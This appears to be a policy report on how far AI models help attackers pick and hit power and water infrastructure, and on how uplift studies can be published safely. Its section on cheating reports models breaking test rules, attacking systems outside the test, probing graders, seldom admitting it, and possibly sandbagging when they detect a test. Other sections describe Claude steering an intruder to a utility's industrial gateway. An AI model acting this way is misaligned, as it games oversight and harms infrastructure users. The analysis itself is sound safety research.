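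Zero Energy's most important limit is probably that no person or AI responded to signs of an intrusion, although it had automated protection software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, found that the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evasion, it scored 52%, up from 51%. This suggests why the lack of active defenders matters, since Zero Energy mostly tested getting in, where the newer model had improved much more than it had at evading defences.

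Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is consistent with the Zero Energy result because that range had the configuration mistake and the institute had switched off one of its standard protections for technical reasons.

Zero Energy also differed from real companies in ways that could make an attack easier or harder. It was small and had no cloud services, real users or accumulated old equipment. A larger, messier network would take longer to search but would probably contain more mistakes. Zorz notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could also improve the results. The institute didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test has no baseline like the one in RAND's trial.

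### The Frenos and Booz Allen tests

Two companies that sell security services have tested AI specifically on industrial systems. They have a commercial reason to publicise alarming results, but the results could still be right, and the institute, which has nothing to sell, has found the same trend. Figures that outsiders can't check warrant more caution.

*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos, a cybersecurity company, asked ten AI models to plan attacks on systems such as the software that monitors water treatment. The company ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 called for a complete attack plan. The models received information about potential targets and had to work out the steps towards a specific objective.

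Three of the ten models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. The best open-weight model from outside the United States succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%. On these figures, the three most successful models were neither frontier nor open-weight, and the frontier models did worse than an open-weight one.

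Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model made 252, and a score of 30% would be uncertain by only about six points either way. Frenos may have classed its top three models as above the frontier, or the categories may have been mixed up in the reporting. Outsiders can't tell which, because Frenos didn't name the models. The figures suggest that some models can do this kind of planning reliably in Frenos's setup, but give little indication of which ones.

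Sabin also doesn't explain how Frenos decided that a plan had succeeded. A plan that looks complete can still fail when someone tries it, for example because the target's equipment differs from the description.

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, had AI agents carry out attacks in an isolated laboratory with physical equipment. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the agents met every objective across eight scenarios. They found their way around unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved equipment within minutes. They reached the control network in just over 16 minutes from a compromised point at the network's edge.

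This result is much better than Mythos Preview's 3 out of 10 on Cooling Tower. The agents may have been better or the scenarios easier, and we can't separate these explanations without a shared test. The laboratory result is most useful as evidence that agents can affect real machinery as well as simulated controllers.

Results also depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it on task. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a separate Booz Allen comparison of 18 models, in which Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, 67 points behind Mythos. When Booz Allen gave Sonnet 5 an attack harness, it rivalled Mythos. Booz Allen concluded that the danger depends on the whole system rather than the model alone. Frenos used a fairly simple harness, and its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin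 that a more capable one could have given the models more of an edge. The low scores in the Frenos test are therefore not a reliable upper limit on what those models could do.

### The intrusion at a Monterrey water utility

One well-documented intrusion gives some direct evidence on whether real attackers use AI to choose targets, which laboratory tests can't show. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government bodies and Monterrey's water and drainage utility.

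Gambit Security, which investigated the wider campaign, recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials. Dragos, an industrial security company, analysed more than 350 items to reconstruct the intrusion at the utility and describes its findings in *AI in the Breach*.

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems and no meaningful knowledge of them, and had given Claude no context about them. Claude still identified a gateway server between the office network and the industrial side as a strategically significant target. It then researched the gateway and tried to get through it, but failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

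Accounts differ on how far Claude acted on its own initiative. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* says that Claude began developing a way in without any prompting specific to industrial systems. In Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, the attacker learned of the gateway from Claude and then told Claude to attack it. The difference matters for judging the model's behaviour but matters little for uplift, because in both accounts the attacker found out about a target they had not been looking for.

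How much uplift this gives depends on the attacker. An attacker with industrial experience would probably have recognised the gateway, although Dragos says mapping a network by hand takes considerably longer than the few hours Claude needed. Someone without that experience could have looked up the server's software in a search engine, but only after singling out this server from all the others. Dragos points out that attackers who know office networks far outnumber those who know industrial ones, so even modest help of this kind could benefit many attackers.

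It is also a single case, and investigators know about it because they recovered the attacker's files. They are less likely to hear about intrusions in which an AI system overlooked industrial systems or directed the attacker to a worthless target. The case shows that AI can point an attacker towards industrial systems, but not how often it does.

Claude recognised that a server led to pumps and valves, which is useful but falls well short of knowing how the plant works, and the attacker never got far enough to need that knowledge. Help Net Security argues that engineering knowledge is what limits industrial attacks, but it goes too far in saying that Claude supplied it. Dragos concluded that the AI models had sped up familiar methods without adding any new ability specific to industrial systems. This conclusion is fairly credible because Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and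 has little to gain by playing down the threat. However, it applies to the models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower.

Attackers who already target industrial equipment are also adopting AI. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) summarises research by the security company Recorded Future on an Iranian group that targets industrial controllers. The group used to rely on personal chatbot accounts but now runs AI tools on its own infrastructure.

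The group probably belongs to the Iranian military unit that France blames for an attack on more than 700 shops in October 2026. The attackers changed settings on the shops' refrigeration controllers, causing fires and destroying food worth tens of millions of euros. Recorded Future has not independently tied the group to that attack, and IntelFusions doesn't report that AI helped to choose the shops. The attack was a common-cause failure rather than a cascade, because the attackers interfered with each shop's equipment directly.

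### Cheating and test awareness

An AI agent can pass a cyber test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute checked for this by having five models find hidden strings of text in simulated systems. The tasks had clear rules and an intended route to each solution. All five models sometimes broke the rules unprompted, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because the automated monitor may have missed some cases.

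Models commonly cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the test and probing the evaluation software for answers. Even if every detected attempt turned a failure into a success, cheating at these rates would raise a success rate by only about 8 to 14 percentage points. That is far too little to explain why models went from failing every run on Zero Energy to passing every one. Cheating could matter more for a result like 3 out of 10, where one run changes the success rate by 10 percentage points. However, the institute measured cheating on narrower tasks than its ranges, so the rates on the ranges may differ.

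Some kinds of cheating are also more informative than others. Finding the answer online shows nothing about a model's ability to attack an unfamiliar network. A model that breaks into a neighbouring system violates the rules of the test, but it demonstrates an ability that a real attacker would be free to use. Similarly, the configuration mistake in Zero Energy made the agents' task easier than intended, but they took a route that the designers hadn't foreseen, which is what the range was meant to test.

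Researchers therefore need to examine how an agent succeeded as well as count its successes. Asking the agent isn't reliable, since The Decoder reports that the models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Their written reasoning was little better as evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of unauthorised actions in 40% of its cheating cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87%.

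Models may also behave differently if they infer that they are being tested. Cyber ranges contain clues. Zero Energy, for example, lacks real users and old equipment. A model that picks up on such clues might refuse to attack or hold back, which would make it look less capable than it is. It might also attack a network more readily if it infers that the network is fake, so the test would overstate how readily it would help with a real attack.

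These effects cast more doubt on failures, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's, than on successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on Zero Energy, so its score there can't understate its ability by much. A model's refusal to attack is also a weaker protection than a lack of ability, since a determined attacker can rephrase a request or switch to a model without safeguards.

### What access tests leave out

All of these tests and intrusions concern access to, or control over, one organisation's systems at a time. None required the AI to work out how the failure of those systems would affect anyone else. If losing one substation would cut off a few streets and losing another would start a regional cascade, a cyber range that checked only for control would give an attacker the same score for taking over either.

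Frenos's test came closer to covering target selection because it involved planning, but the researchers set its models' objectives. In Monterrey, Claude did choose a target, but it was choosing which computer led to the industrial equipment. It could do this from information about the utility's own network, without knowing which other services in the city relied on the water.

Some of the skills the agents showed on Zero Energy would help find chokepoints, especially forming a hypothesis, testing it and trying again for many hours. But an agent attacking a computer network can see whether each attempt works, while one looking for the start of a cascade could test its guesses only on a simulation. Persistence would therefore help only as far as the simulation matched the real grid.

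Better hacking could indirectly improve the choice of targets, because an intruder in an operator's computers might be able to read operating data that outsiders lack. None of these tests checked whether an agent that had broken in could use what it found to predict where a failure would spread.

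## Would better target choice lead to greater damage?

Knowing where a cascade would start lets an attacker do more damage only if poor target choice was the limit. If the limit was something else, such as a shortage of skilled people, a better list of targets changes little. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines the limits on a very large attack. It was online by January 2026, before most of that year's advances in AI hacking.

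### The $100 billion scenario

GovAI estimates that a blackout would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage. That is 700 million person-days without power, or about $140 of damage per person-day.

GovAI estimates that this scenario would cause about 10,000 times as much disruption as any grid cyberattack on record. The Iberian blackout affected 55 million people for about ten hours, or 23 million person-days, so the scenario is about 30 times as large. If person-days are the right measure, the Iberian blackout, which was an accident, was about 300 times as disruptive as any known cyberattack on a grid.

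The Iberian blackout fell short of the scenario mainly in duration. It reached more than half as many people as the scenario requires but lasted only about a seventeenth as long. A well-chosen starting point might help a failure spread to more people, but how long they go without power depends much more on what has broken and how quickly operators can restart the grid.

GovAI looked at two broad ways such an attack might happen and found no single narrow technical bottleneck. Attackers appear to be limited mainly by their capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. A group that can manage only five operations at once gains almost nothing from a perfect list of fifty targets. On this argument, better target choice alone would add little to the risk of a $100 billion attack.

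The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached a similar view before AI agents were capable. It wrote that a grid attack would need an organisation able to recruit and coordinate a varied team over many months, and it therefore considered states the most likely attackers.

### Fewer operations

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the number of targets is fixed. If better analysis let an attacker cause the same blackout with fewer operations, the attacker would have less to coordinate.

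An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the operations in an attack are independent, and the attack works only if all of them succeed without alerting anyone. The table gives the chance that the attack works.

| Chance of success for each operation | 50 operations needed | 10 operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | effectively zero | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 35% |
| 99% | 61% | 90% |

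For a fairly competent attacker with a 90% chance of success at each target, cutting the number of targets from 50 to 10 raises the plan's chance of success from almost zero to about a third. The same cut raises a weak attacker's chance by a very large factor, but only to one in a thousand. Better target choice can therefore matter a great deal even when coordination is the binding constraint, but mainly for attackers who are already good at everything else.

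A real attack could survive some failures, so the example understates the attacker's chance of success. But it also treats the operations as independent, which overstates that chance, because defenders who discover one intrusion will look for others.

It is also unclear whether analysis could cut the number of targets by nearly that much. GovAI presumably assumed a sensible choice of targets when it gave its range of dozens to hundreds, which would leave less to gain from analysis. Cascade models also often disagree about where a failure will spread, so an attacker who relied on one to plan for the minimum number of targets would be taking a large risk.

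An attack on Poland's energy sector in late December 2025 is a partial test of whether target choice limits damage. CircleID's *Why the Blackout Never Happened* describes a coordinated operation against communication links between grid operators and numerous generating sites across the country. The Polish government said that it had detected and neutralised the attack and that no blackout followed. The attackers could already coordinate operations against many sites at once, but that wasn't enough to cause a blackout. The defenders may have responded quickly, or the grid may have been able to run without what the attackers hit. Target choice limited the damage only if the second explanation is right, and the public account doesn't settle that.

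### Coordination by AI agents

AI might also supply the coordination. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, argues that skilled labour has been the main constraint on the number of cyberattacks and that AI is removing this constraint. If so, the constraint that GovAI considers binding is the one AI can most easily relax.

The late-2026 results support this on labour. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all its runs on the Zero Energy range, and at their median cost, a hundred break-ins would cost about $17,000. Few people expected this so soon. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of GovAI called attacks on critical infrastructure "a very high capability bar", because they involve very diverse tasks and a lot of autonomous work in unfamiliar environments. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told the same outlet that the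 results of early attempts to have an AI break into a network "aren't great", but predicted that they would improve. Both judgements were reasonable at the time, but Schneier's description and much of Halstead's are now out of date.

Coordinating an attack across many networks takes skills beyond those needed to break into each one. Each run on the British range involved one small, undefended network. In a campaign, the first intrusion has to stay hidden until the last one is ready, and Irregular's tests showed almost no recent improvement in evasion. The range runs also did not test whether agents could time their actions across many organisations, or recover when one organisation changed its systems partway through.

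GovAI's premise that the operations are hard to staff is therefore much weaker than it was in January, while its premise that they are hard to synchronise and conceal is mostly untested. If AI eases both difficulties, attackers will be limited by something else, plausibly their knowledge of how the networks behave, so target choice could matter more as hacking gets easier.

Defenders can limit the damage by making critical networks harder to get into, even if nobody knows which targets an attacker would choose. Andrew Faulhaber argues in *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that the harder it is to get into many critical networks, the harder it is to cause simultaneous effects.

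### States

The most capable states probably need little help with target choice. They can employ power engineers, and some already have access to other countries' energy systems. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* describes strong evidence that China has infiltrated American energy systems, without causing outages, so that it could disrupt them in a future conflict. It also mentions reports that US Cyber Command turned power off and on in Venezuela in January 2026 to support the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

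According to GovAI, the prospect of retaliation or escalation restrains such states, at least outside active conflict. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, made the same point in Axios' *The Big One*, adding that the American response would not necessarily stay in cyberspace. GovAI concludes that it is unclear how lowering the technical barriers for these states would affect the risk.

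It is unclear whether better target choice would lead to greater damage, partly because a state may not want the largest possible blackout. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a risk model of a state that wants the option of causing billions of dollars in losses, but not so much damage that retaliation would be certain. A cascade is a problem for that state because nobody can say where it will stop. Better prediction might let the state do less damage than it otherwise would have, but might also make it more willing to attack. A measure of uplift based only on the size of the blackout would miss this.

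Retaliation also does not deter accidents. Nakasone raised the possibility that a state that had broken into critical systems could lose control of an AI agent and accidentally cause an outage. The former officials and other experts Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack.

### Criminals, terrorists and individuals

Less capable groups are harder to deter, but analysis is not the only capability they lack. A group that can't get into a utility's control systems can't make use of a list of the most important ones. GovAI argues that an AI system able to give such a group everything it needs for a $100 billion grid attack would probably pose more serious risks in other fields.

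Others are more worried. Faulhaber expects that terrorist organisations and individuals may become able to carry out large-scale attacks. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argues that an AI able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish would in effect be a new superweapon, comparable to nuclear weapons in the harm it threatens and possibly easier to acquire. GovAI agrees that such an AI would be dangerous, but argues that other dangers would probably have forced a response by the time it existed.

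Many of these groups don't want a cascade. One of the 2025 risk models describes a criminal gang of about ten people with around $1 million in resources, seeking an average ransom of about $1 million. A good target for them is a victim who will pay. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that someone could in theory already abuse an AI model by asking it to identify vulnerable hospitals. That would be uplift in choosing targets, and it could kill people, but it wouldn't require understanding how failures spread.

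Cascade analysis would probably help mid-level attackers most. They can run several competent operations but have no power engineers, and they worry less about retaliation than a large state does. The intruder in Monterrey partly fit this description, being good at office networks but ignorant of industrial ones. Nobody has published an estimate of the number of such groups, and AI that makes hacking easier will increase it.

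### The case for $10 billion

A capability threshold is useful if crossing it changes what a developer does. GovAI thinks the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions designed for it alone. Other risks would probably have triggered precautions before the risk from less skilled attackers did, and it is unclear whether the precautions would reduce the risk from the strongest states.

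GovAI suggests that attacks costing $10 billion appear "qualitatively easier" and may provide a more useful threshold. But they are easier only by comparison. If costs rise in proportion to person-days, $10 billion corresponds to 70 million person-days, about three times the Iberian blackout and roughly 1,000 times the worst grid cyberattack on record. Halstead told Transformer that NotPetya, which also caused $10 billion in damage, was potentially the costliest cyberattack in history, and that very large cyberattacks usually cost hundreds of millions. However, *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund finding that extreme losses had quadrupled since 2017.

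GovAI's reasoning for setting target choice aside at $100 billion may not apply at the lower threshold it prefers. A smaller attack presumably needs fewer simultaneous operations, so coordination is less of an obstacle and target choice could account for more of the remaining difficulty.

### Objections to counting in money

Any monetary threshold depends on converting a blackout into dollars, and the conversions vary widely. Insurance Journal reported a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge in which a cyberattack leaves 93 million Americans without power and causes losses of up to $1 trillion. That is up to ten times GovAI's figure for slightly fewer people. Some of the difference may come from the length of the outage or the losses each group counted, but a developer using a $100 billion threshold could reach opposite conclusions about the same attack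 depending on which estimate it used. Estimates for AI disasters are often even rougher. For one scenario, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) took the damage from two hurricanes and scaled it up as if each had hit the whole United States.

Measuring damage in dollars also gives less weight to small or poor places. Hurricane Maria caused an estimated $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, equal to 87% of the island's annual economic output, but would fall short of a $100 billion threshold. A country with a smaller economy could lose nearly everything without its losses reaching $10 billion.

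A third difficulty is whether to count single events or totals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, treated $20 billion a year worldwide as a catastrophic level of economic damage. One of the experts objected that present-day cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed that level, and compared them to earthquakes, which are costly and impossible to prevent entirely, but which a prepared society recovers from. So an annual total can pass the threshold without anything most people would call a catastrophe. A threshold for single incidents would exclude any number of attacks just below it, but some of the officials Axios interviewed thought a series of smaller attacks could be as dangerous as one big one.

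None of these figures measures uplift either, so anyone choosing a threshold needs to say whether it applies to all the damage from an attack or only to the part AI added.

### Infrastructure in company frameworks and law

The law already uses a much lower figure than GovAI's. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers risks of a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage or losses, in a single incident. It also covers large cyberattacks on critical systems.

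At GovAI's implied rate of $140 per person-day, a blackout as large as the Iberian one would cost about $3.3 billion, well above the legal threshold but well below GovAI's preferred one. It would also meet the test for deaths under the statistical estimate of 167, but not under the official count of eight.

OpenAI sorts cyber capabilities into three tiers. A model reaches the second if it gives small organisations substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks to scaling their operations, which is close to the constraint GovAI identified. It reaches the third if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from a high-level goal. Devising a strategy could include choosing targets, but the model must also carry it out, so even excellent cascade prediction would not put a model in the third tier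 if people did the hacking.

OpenAI's older voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two capability levels. OpenAI won't release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model with Critical capability requires safeguards even during development. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. Later that month, it was rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

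The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyber or infrastructure, and it gives no dollar figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, with examples such as the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves legal definitions to separate documents. Anthropic says its compliance framework for SB 53 does cover cyber offence, in tiers. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal for legislation, Anthropic names hospitals and the energy grid as systems that need protection, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that the filters on Claude Fable 5 are meant to block cyber-physical sabotage.

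Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, the test was whether a model gives enough uplift in high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Because this test is based on harm rather than particular hacking skills, it could cover target choice, but only as part of a cyberattack.

The European code requires developers to consider cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote a sample framework based on the code in which developers also identify other systemic risks specific to a model's capabilities. A developer could use that step to assess infrastructure analysis as a separate risk.

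The published thresholds described here don't treat target analysis separately from hacking, partly because the documents share origins. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, so a category missing from the early frameworks could easily be missing from the laws. Target analysis is also hard to police, because a planner deciding what to reinforce asks much the same questions as an attacker.

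The omission would matter little if $100 billion were the only level of concern and coordination remained the main obstacle. It is harder to defend at $1 billion, because an attack of that size needs far fewer operations, and a model could help choose targets without scoring any higher on the hacking tests that developers use to decide whether it has crossed a threshold.

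## How can uplift be tested and reported without releasing dangerous detail?

A study of how much AI helps people find chokepoints would produce material an attacker might want, including the tasks, the best answers, and transcripts showing how participants got useful help from a model. Publishing all of it could cause some of the harm the researchers were trying to measure, but nobody could check their results if they published none of it. Researchers and officials argued over the same problem in infrastructure research long before language models existed.

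### Earlier disputes over publication

In 2003 Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University in Virginia, mapped the fibre-optic cables that connect American businesses and industries. According to *Dissertation Becomes Terrorist Treasure Map* (2003), which quotes the Washington Post, companies wanted to seize the work and government officials wanted to suppress it. Fox News reported that some officials wanted to classify it, and that one at the Department of Homeland Security called it a "cookbook". beSpacific's *Dissertation Raises Post 9/11 Security Concerns* quotes Richard Clarke, who had recently left as the White House's cyberterrorism chief, as saying that Gorman should get his grade and then he and his professor should burn the dissertation.

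Gorman had built the maps from information that anyone could find on the internet. His contribution was to combine the sources, so withdrawing any one of them would have achieved little. The university didn't burn the work, and by August it was describing a sponsored extension of it as an example of cooperation between government, business and universities (George Mason University, 2003).

The alarm over a Chinese paper in 2010 was only partly about its content. Benton Institute's *Academic Paper in China Sets Off Alarms in US* recounts how Larry Wortzel, a military strategist, told a House committee that researchers in China had published a paper on how to attack part of the American grid and cause a cascade. Wang Jianwei, an engineering student, had written it with his professor, Rong Lili, and an international journal had published it the year before. China Digital Times' *Paper in China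 Sets Off Alarms in U.S* (2010) quotes the security researcher Nart Villeneuve, who warned that treating every Chinese move as hostile "builds paranoia into the system".

Wang told the New York Times, in a passage quoted on Slashdot, that researchers describe an "attack" to see what would happen and that the aim was to protect the network. American scientists who read the paper agreed that it was a conventional exercise and that nobody could use it to take down a grid. Wang and Rong had used a connection-based model, a kind that Hines and colleagues found could be misleading about real grids. By then nobody could have withheld the paper, and neither dispute seems to have led to a new rule on publication.

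A leak in 2014 led to new legal limits on disclosing information about the American grid. The Wall Street Journal reported the conclusions of a confidential grid analysis by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between American states. The newspaper left out the list of sites, but FERC's acting head, Cheryl LaFleur, criticised the decision to publish. The Energy Department's inspector general concluded that FERC should have classified the material when it was created. In December 2015 Congress set up a protected category for critical electric infrastructure information. This information is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and FERC staff who deliberately leak it face sanctions. But the law also required FERC to help operators and governments share such information, and each designation lapses after five years unless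 FERC renews it.

*Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System*, a report by a committee of the US National Academies, is an example of a government withholding too much. When the committee finished it in 2007, the Department of Homeland Security, which had paid for it, classified all of it. The committee believed it contained nothing restricted. After the Academies asked for a new review, the department cleared all but several pages, and the report came out in 2012. Much of its advice was about protecting the grid and restoring power faster, so the secrecy kept it from many of the people who could have used it.

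### Synthetic networks and altered data

The Oak Ridge researchers avoided much of this problem by testing models on a synthetic grid. Engineers design synthetic grids to match the broad statistics of real ones, such as how many lines meet at a typical substation, without copying any of them. Researchers can safely publish a weak point in a synthetic grid, in the sense that it doesn't correspond to a place anyone could attack.

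A synthetic network matches real ones only in the features that its designers chose to reproduce. Real networks also have unplanned features, such as a temporary connection that nobody replaced, and some chokepoints may depend on them. For linked networks, designers also have to invent the dependencies, and they have much less data to base them on. Studies that use synthetic networks don't measure how much AI helps with gathering information. With popular synthetic grids, a model may recall published solutions unless researchers alter the grid, as Rojas and colleagues did.

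Another approach is to start with a real grid and change the numbers before releasing them. Differential privacy, which researchers developed to protect personal data, does this by adding random noise. The publisher chooses how large a difference to hide, α, and a privacy setting, ε. With the most common type of noise, the average error is

α/ε.

If two possible true values differ by no more than α, any published figure is at most e^ε times as likely under one as under the other.

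Suppose a power line can carry 100 megawatts, and the publisher wants to hide differences of up to 20 megawatts with ε set to 1. The average error is then 20 megawatts, and any published figure is at most 2.7 times as likely under one true capacity as under another within 20 megawatts of it. The noise can also make a healthy line look overloaded. If the line is carrying 90 megawatts, there is a 30% chance that its published capacity will be below 90.

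Researchers who have adapted the method to power grids therefore adjust the noisy numbers until the grid works again at roughly its original cost. The altered grid is good enough for many studies of prices or software, but less suitable for studying cascades. A cascade can depend on whether one line is slightly above its limit, so the altered grid may have different weak points from the real one. That matters less in an uplift trial, because researchers can calculate the right answers from the altered grid. Security is the bigger worry, because noise in the numbers doesn't hide which parts connect to which, and someone with a map might recognise the original.

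### Proxy tasks

Researchers can also replace the dangerous task with a safer one that needs similar skills. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Some of the steps resemble procedures that could help a malicious actor, but the product is harmless. The researchers kept the volunteers apart and monitored them for safety.

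Using a proxy makes it less certain what the result means. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) report from interviews with people who run such studies that good proxies are hard to design and their quality is hard to judge. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had the same worry about a cybersecurity trial, and asked why anyone should care about the uplift if the tasks weren't realistic.

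Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check whether a harmless proxy task is a valid substitute for a dangerous one. They would describe each task with 18 numbers, covering features such as its complexity, the knowledge it needs and how easily others could detect it, and use them to calculate how similar the two tasks are. They would then estimate from past studies how likely a proxy with that similarity is to be valid. In their worked example, making a harmless protein has a similarity of 0.78 to planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials, which gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid.

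The numbers in the example are illustrative, but they show how easily such a formula could over-reassure people. With the same settings, it would give a proxy with a similarity of zero a 68% chance of being valid. "Valid" also means only that uplift on the two tasks has a correlation of at least 0.25, and at 0.25, uplift on one task accounts for about 6% of the variation in uplift on the other. To set the formula properly, researchers would need to measure uplift on some dangerous tasks, which is what they use proxies to avoid. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest starting with tasks similar to but distinct from the proxy. This is safer, but researchers would still have to judge whether the results carry over to dangerous tasks.

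Computer-based tests can capture more of the real task for infrastructure than for biology. Many of McCaslin's interviewees thought that planning an attack on paper was a highly dubious proxy for a biological threat, because so much of the difficulty is in the laboratory. Looking for infrastructure chokepoints, however, is desk work in real life too. A test that closely resembles a real search better predicts performance on one, but its answers and transcripts would also be more useful to an attacker.

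### Participants, computers and transcripts

Vetting reduces the risk that a participant will misuse what they learn. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to their study of weapons planning. Over 2,000 registered, and staff checked each one by hand, which eventually yielded 527 usable teams. The registration survey asked about citizenship, military affiliation and education, but the stated purpose of the checks was to confirm that people had the right level of knowledge, which is easier than checking whether they are trustworthy.

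Strict vetting also makes participants less like attackers. For example, Vaccaro and colleagues list a cybersecurity study in which Meta used 62 internal volunteers. A company can presumably trust its staff more than strangers, but its staff probably know more about AI than most novices do. Legal restrictions can slow a study too. McCaslin and colleagues give sample wording for a developer that couldn't recruit human experts because export control approval alone would have taken 6 to 12 months. By then, a better model would probably have replaced the one being tested.

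Running tests on computers with no internet connection makes it harder for tasks and transcripts to leak. It also protects outsiders from the AI, since some models in UK AISI's tests attacked systems outside the test. But the leading commercial models run on their developers' servers, so researchers would need an open-weight model or a developer's help. The control group would also lose its search engine, which would lower the baseline and could make uplift look larger than it is.

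Partial isolation is a reasonable compromise for many studies. Paskov's interviewees suggested giving participants restricted laptops or blocking particular websites to stop the control group from using AI. The same controls would also make it harder to copy material out of the study.

After a study, researchers can restrict access to the tasks and transcripts. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), compares publishing misuse tests in full to giving the public a step-by-step adversarial playbook. It recommends that evaluators withhold a sensitive dataset but describe how they made and checked it, perhaps with some invented examples. Outsiders then can't repeat the study or check the tasks for mistakes, and they may not even know what the participants did. One of Paskov's interviewees complained that developers' reports often don't make clear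 whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise.

### Why an automatic score is sensitive

A trial on chokepoints could score each answer by how much disruption it causes in a simulation. Developers use similar scoring to train many models through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program that gives high scores to harmful choices could therefore train a model to make them, even if its designers intended it only for testing.

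The scoring program would be useful to an attacker even without any training. Suppose 1% of a model's guesses are very good. An attacker who couldn't score the guesses would have no way to tell which ones those were. With the program, the attacker could ask for 300 guesses, which would give a 95% chance of at least one very good one, and use the scores to find it.

Weapons studies rely on human judgement, which makes their scoring methods harder to use for training a model. In Gupta's study, at least two technical and two operational experts rated each plan, which is far too slow for training on thousands of attempts. Simulation would make a network study cheaper and its scores more consistent, but a cheap, consistent scoring program would also be useful for training a model.

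It is debatable how much danger a published scoring program would add. Cascade simulators are already public, and a model trained on an invented grid would learn that grid's weak points along with the simulator's mistakes. But some of the skill would probably transfer to other grids, as it did when Biswas and Naeini tested their AI on an unfamiliar grid. The danger would be much greater if the program used data on a real network.

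SecureBio, an American organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, doesn't give developers the solutions or scoring information for its private tests. It reports only overall results so that developers can't train for particular tasks. It also forbids them to train on any part of its tests, and keeps some tasks entirely to itself to check whether the others have leaked. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as a shared interest, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

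Secrecy also keeps a test valid. If a model has trained on the answers, its score no longer shows how well it can solve new problems. ISED argues that this risk falls substantially only when testers withhold a large part of the test, because developers can use the published part to generate similar training data.

### What a public report can contain

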